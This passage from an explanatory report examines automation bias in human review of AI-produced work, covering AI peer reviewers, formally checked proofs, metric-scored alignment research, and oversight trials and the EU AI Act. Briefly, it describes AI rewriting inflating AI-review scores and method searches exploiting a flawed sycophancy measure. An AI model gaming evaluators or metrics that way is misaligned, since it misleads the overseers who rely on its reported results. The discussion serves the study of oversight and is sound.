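Unread AI reviews would be especially harmful for AI-written papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared human and AI reviews of ICLR 2026 papers and found that AI reviewers agreed with each other too much. It also found that having a language model rewrite a paper significantly raised its scores from AI reviewers by changing the style, without improving the science. Three favourable AI reviews are therefore much weaker evidence than three favourable human ones, and an editor who can't tell them apart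 may think three people have checked the paper.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics can avoid much of this problem. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer has checked the proof, so a reviewer doesn't have to follow every step.

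A reviewer still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the problem. It must contain the right equations and require that the fluid start out moving smoothly and that the force stay smooth. Without the last condition, a force that itself becomes infinite could produce infinite speeds, and the computer would accept a correct proof of an uninteresting theorem. The reviewer also has to check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption that somebody added to the file.

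The Navier–Stokes results illustrate why the exact statement matters. The official problem accepts a blowup under a smooth force as a solution, but mathematicians also wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Like the proof for the forced case, it has a version that a computer can check. A proof checker would accept either theorem, so readers have to read the statement to know which question a proof answers.

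When a computer checks a proof, reviewers still have to check the statement being proved. The statement is normally far shorter than the proof, so one expert can study it closely, and many others can do the same without following the proof. But it may depend on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in one of them can be as easy to overlook as a wrong formula in a paper. Reviewers can still rubber-stamp the result if they all see that the computer has accepted the proof and assume that somebody else has read the definitions.

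A proof checker also can't determine whether a result is important or who deserves credit for it. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Few other fields have an equally reliable checker. Ding and colleagues treat formal proof as the purest case of machine verification. They place tests that run code and physical measurements below it, and an AI model's own opinion near the bottom. Nine of the systems in their survey ran the whole research loop on their own, but none of those built on language models had shown that an independently validated outside check guided its work.

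### Research that a measurement scores

Some research can be partly checked by measurement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents at Anthropic that worked on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

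Experiments scored each method, so nobody had to guess from a proposal which would work. This avoids the weakness that Baig and colleagues found in expert judgment of proposals, but people still have to judge whether the measure is right.

Suppose a test of sycophancy counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A method that trained the model never to change its answer would get a perfect score, but the model would also keep its wrong answers when users corrected them. A reviewer who looked only at the score would approve the method. Asking what else could produce that score would lead the reviewer to want a second test, in which the user's objection is sometimes right.

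Checking the measure can take much less time than checking every method, since one measure may score thousands of attempts. But a fault in the measure affects every score. A larger search is also more likely to find a method that exploits the fault, even if no agent intends to cheat. A researcher who tries five methods might never come across the stubborn model, while agents that try 5,000 probably would.

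Luck can have a similar effect. Jr. AI Scientist gets up to 50 attempts to improve its method, and Miyai and colleagues end that stage as soon as one attempt beats the published baseline. If the new method is no better than the baseline and each attempt has a 50% chance of beating it by luck, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the first five attempts will. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many attempts came before the successful one, or to see the successful method tested again on new data.

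Physical measurements need the same scrutiny. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified what it made. The robots had run the experiments, so the dispute was about whether A-Lab's developers had interpreted the measurements correctly.

The alignment results apply only to failures that researchers already know how to measure. They are good evidence that AI agents can improve a well-chosen score, but they don't show that people can safely approve AI-produced work on problems that have no such score.

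### When the human answer is wrong

A reviewer who works out the answer independently can make mistakes too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The graders had first marked several of these answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

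If the graders had simply trusted their answer key, they would have rejected correct work. That would have looked like automation neglect, even if they had no distrust of AI and only assumed that an expert's solution was correct. A referee could make the same mistake by rejecting an AI-written paper because it contradicts a published formula.

The rechecking may also have missed some errors. If the expert and the model made the same mistake, their answers would agree, and graders would have less reason to look again. A shared mistake is unlikely to happen by chance in a long calculation, but it is more plausible if both relied on the same faulty formula from the literature. A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee a correct derivation, and most research questions don't come with an answer key.

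Suppose an AI gets 2% of such calculations wrong, an expert gets 6% wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 calculations they would disagree about 79 times, and the AI would be right in about three quarters of those cases. An expert who investigated each disagreement could correct nearly all of the AI's 20 errors. An expert who assumed the AI was wrong whenever they disagreed would replace its answers with their own, and the number of wrong results would rise from 20 to 60.

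## Trials of ways to make reviewers check

A remedy for rubber-stamping has to make reviewers better at telling correct work from faulty work, since one that only made them reject more would also make them reject more good work. Most trials of such remedies come from flight simulators and similar tasks. These trials also help test explanations of why people skip checks. If people check more once they have to answer for mistakes, they were able to check all along. If better information helps, they may have been willing to check but unsure where to look. This reasoning has limits, because a remedy can work without removing the cause of the problem.

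### Answering for the result

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 181 people who worked with an imperfect automated aid. They held some participants accountable for accuracy, some for overall performance and some for speed. Those accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors, but those accountable for speed did not.

The participants accountable for accuracy had no better instruments than the others, so at least some of the usual errors come from how people use their attention, not from what they can see. The result for speed suggests that accountability alone isn't enough. Cigna's monthly scorecards made doctors accountable for volume, and this trial gives no reason to expect that to improve checking.

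Accountability had less effect on professionals. In Mosier and colleagues' earlier simulator study of airline pilots, making some of the pilots answerable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues sorted the pilots into these groups after the flights. The pattern can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more.

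The two studies are compatible if pilots already feel responsible for their passengers' lives, so that an experimenter's request adds little, while students start with almost nothing at stake. By that reasoning, accountability would do more for an anonymous referee than for an author whose name is on the paper. Accountability clearly doesn't guarantee checking, since the lawyers who filed invented citations already had a legal duty to verify them. A small bonus for accuracy also made no consistent difference to the crowdworkers who checked emissions data.

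### A second person

Skitka tested whether adding a reviewer helps, using 144 students in the flight simulation described earlier. Forty-eight flew alone and the rest formed 48 two-person crews. The aid again failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. In the crews, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems.

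Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The two-person crews did not differ significantly from the students who flew alone on either measure.

If two people each independently miss 31% of problems, both will miss the same problem only about 10% of the time. A crew should then have missed about 0.6 of the six events on average. One reason crews did worse may be that people make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone.

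But the co-pilots also had sums to do, so the experiment can't separate the effects of low effort from those of divided attention. The two students watched the same screen and read the same messages from the aid, so they were likely to make the same mistakes. With only 48 crews and 48 individuals, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of half an error out of six, but it does rule out an improvement close to what two independent checkers would bring.

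Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study. A companion study at NASA found that pairs of professional pilots also made these errors, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

### Warnings, instructions and practice with failures

The crew experiment also compared three kinds of training. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told another that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Showing half of all participants the word "Verify" with every instruction from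 the aid had no effect.

Ordering people to check therefore did little, while explaining the mistake to them helped more. This is evidence against the idea that people can't control automation bias, though students with the best training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training did not reduce omission errors, probably because a wrong instruction can remind people of the lesson, whereas nothing on the screen reminds them when an aid fails to report a problem.

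Practice with failures can reduce omission errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues later used, and analysed the results of 23. They told all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail. During training, it worked perfectly for half the students and failed to report two of the ten faults for the other half. To make sure the second group noticed these failures, the experimenters had them record every fault and told them how they had done.

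In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Of the students who had only heard that it could fail, 80% also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen it fail in training. The students who had seen it fail also looked at more readings while the aid was reporting no problem, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

This advantage disappeared after the aid had failed once. When it missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice. The untrained students had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. They could learn from that failure because the life-support system soon went visibly wrong.

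Seeing the aid miss faults also did little to make students check its diagnoses. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, at the end of the test, 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. On average, they had been checking only 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, whether or not they had seen the aid miss faults. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't look for faults more when the aid reported none.

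The students seem to have judged each function by its own record. Too much trust in the system overall can't easily explain the result, because a failure of one function should then have made them warier of the others. Judging functions separately is reasonable when they really are separate, but it means a scientist who has caught an AI system inventing references may check its references more carefully and its formulas no more than before.

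In a related experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*) varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. They also found that failures had especially strong effects. None of these experiments shows how long those effects last once the aid is right again.

### Showing when the machine is unsure

Someone who knows only that an aid is right 90% of the time can't tell which of its advice is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether more specific information helps. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised them how to handle it. All of them knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

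Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more correctly. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. These were experienced pilots with good reason to be careful, so some apparent complacency may come from a lack of information about when to be careful.

In a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, similar cues about the accuracy of AI advice raised scores by 7.6 points. The cues may have led the physicians to examine doubtful advice more closely, or the physicians may simply have rejected whatever a cue marked as doubtful. Both habits raise scores when the cues are good, so the higher scores don't show which one the physicians adopted. If they simply rejected the marked advice, they were deferring to the cue instead of the advice, and if an AI system produced the cue, they were still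 relying on a machine.

Both can happen at once in research review. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI-written analyses are wrong, and that the AI marks 20 as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones. A reviewer has time to check 20 analyses and catches 70% of the errors in those. Checking 20 at random would catch 1.4 errors on average, while checking the 20 doubtful ones would catch 5.6. The reviewer now uses judgment where it is most useful, but approves the other 80 without checking them because the AI was confident. The two wrong analyses among those 80 will get through. If the AI's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the reviewer catches no more errors on average than by checking at random, and may feel much safer.

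The pilots' reversals are the best evidence of judgment in these trials, because the pilots were responding to the aircraft and not just to the display. A direct test of judgment would include some misleading cues, such as high confidence in a wrong answer. People who still used their own judgment would catch some of these errors, while people who simply followed the cue would do worse than those who saw no cue. The mammogram readers who dismissed suspicious areas after seeing an AI's low scores may have been following the cue in this way.

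### Making people think first

Another approach makes it harder to accept an answer immediately, without giving people any extra information. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions by estimating how much carbohydrate they would save and how similar the flavour would be.

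Some participants saw the suggestion at once. In one version of this, a note showed how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. Three other versions, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions, slowed participants down by making them click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The table combines the versions in each category, because the differences within categories weren't significant.

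| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People could often find the right ingredient by themselves, but most stopped doing so when shown a wrong suggestion. Slowing them down recovered just under half of the loss. The delay gave them no new facts, so the improvement supports the view that people accept machine advice partly to save effort. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*.

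Overall accuracy barely changed, however. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the table implies that when it was right, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for people who had to think first. Thinking first therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right, though the five-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded figures. If people behaved the same way with other AI systems, thinking first would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about four points. The loss on questions the AI gets right may be worth accepting where a missed error does much more harm than a rejected correct answer.

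The gains were also smaller on the full task, which required choosing the best replacement as well as finding the right ingredient. When the AI was wrong, 9% of answers from people who had to think first were fully correct, compared with 3% from those who saw the suggestion at once and 18% from people without AI. This improvement was significant only among participants who said they enjoy demanding thinking. On the simpler task of finding the ingredient, they and the other participants improved by similar amounts.

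Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the versions that helped most, though the average difference was small. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people who had to think first gave it 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 from the others. That difference could be chance, but those who had to think first did find the system significantly more complex. More clearly, individuals who liked or trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between such designs.

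The note about the AI's confidence worked no better than the plain suggestion. McGuirl and Sarter's confidence display did help, but their pilots could also feel whether the aircraft was responding, and someone looking at a photograph of a meal has no comparable check. Confidence information may help mainly when people have other evidence to combine it with. Making people choose first also failed with Pesapane's radiologists.

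### Awareness as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Under its *Article 14*, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must enable overseers to remain aware that they may trust the output automatically or too much, and to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

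The duty doesn't apply yet, so there is no experience of how it works in practice. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new schedule covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, so most AI systems that write research papers would probably fall outside the article anyway.

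Of these trials, Skitka's training about automation bias came closest to testing awareness. The training, which included a demonstration, practice and an instruction to check everything, reduced commission errors by a third compared with ordinary training but left omission errors unchanged. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat the duty as a simple notification requirement. A notice may achieve no more than the word "Verify" did on Skitka's screens.

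Laux and Ruschemeier also object that Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, while the organisation using the system controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload. A separate article requires that organisation to assign competent, trained people and support them, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider and the organisation should both be responsible and that, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, it should require measures that actually reduce the bias. They add that too much emphasis on automation bias could push overseers into rejecting correct output, which seems to have happened to some extent when Buçinca's participants had to think first.

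Enforcement would be difficult under either reading. One bad decision can't prove that an overseer was biased, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the timestamps of overseers' decisions. That would not have worked for the crowdworkers, who spent as long on their wrong answers as on their right ones.

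Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Skitka's results for crews are weak evidence against such a rule, because the crew members shared a screen and a set of buttons. Two people who examine the evidence separately should make fewer of the same mistakes, provided that the second doesn't know what the first decided. None of the trials described here tested that arrangement.

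Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and raises a more basic objection, that people can't do the oversight these policies ask of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. One reason is that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Green says in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Training, accountability and a forced pause don't give reviewers more time, and a pause takes up some of the time they have.

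The trials show that it is too strong to say people "can't" oversee these systems, since they caught more errors when they were held accountable for accuracy, had practised with failures or had to think first. But Skitka's students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions after the most successful training, and Buçinca's participants followed 48% of the wrong suggestions even when they had to think first. Green's worry about false security applies even if oversight catches some errors. Suppose an overseer catches half of a system's errors, and an agency relies on that overseer to justify a system that makes three times as many errors as it would otherwise accept. The public is then exposed to 1.5 times as many errors as the agency would have accepted without the overseer.
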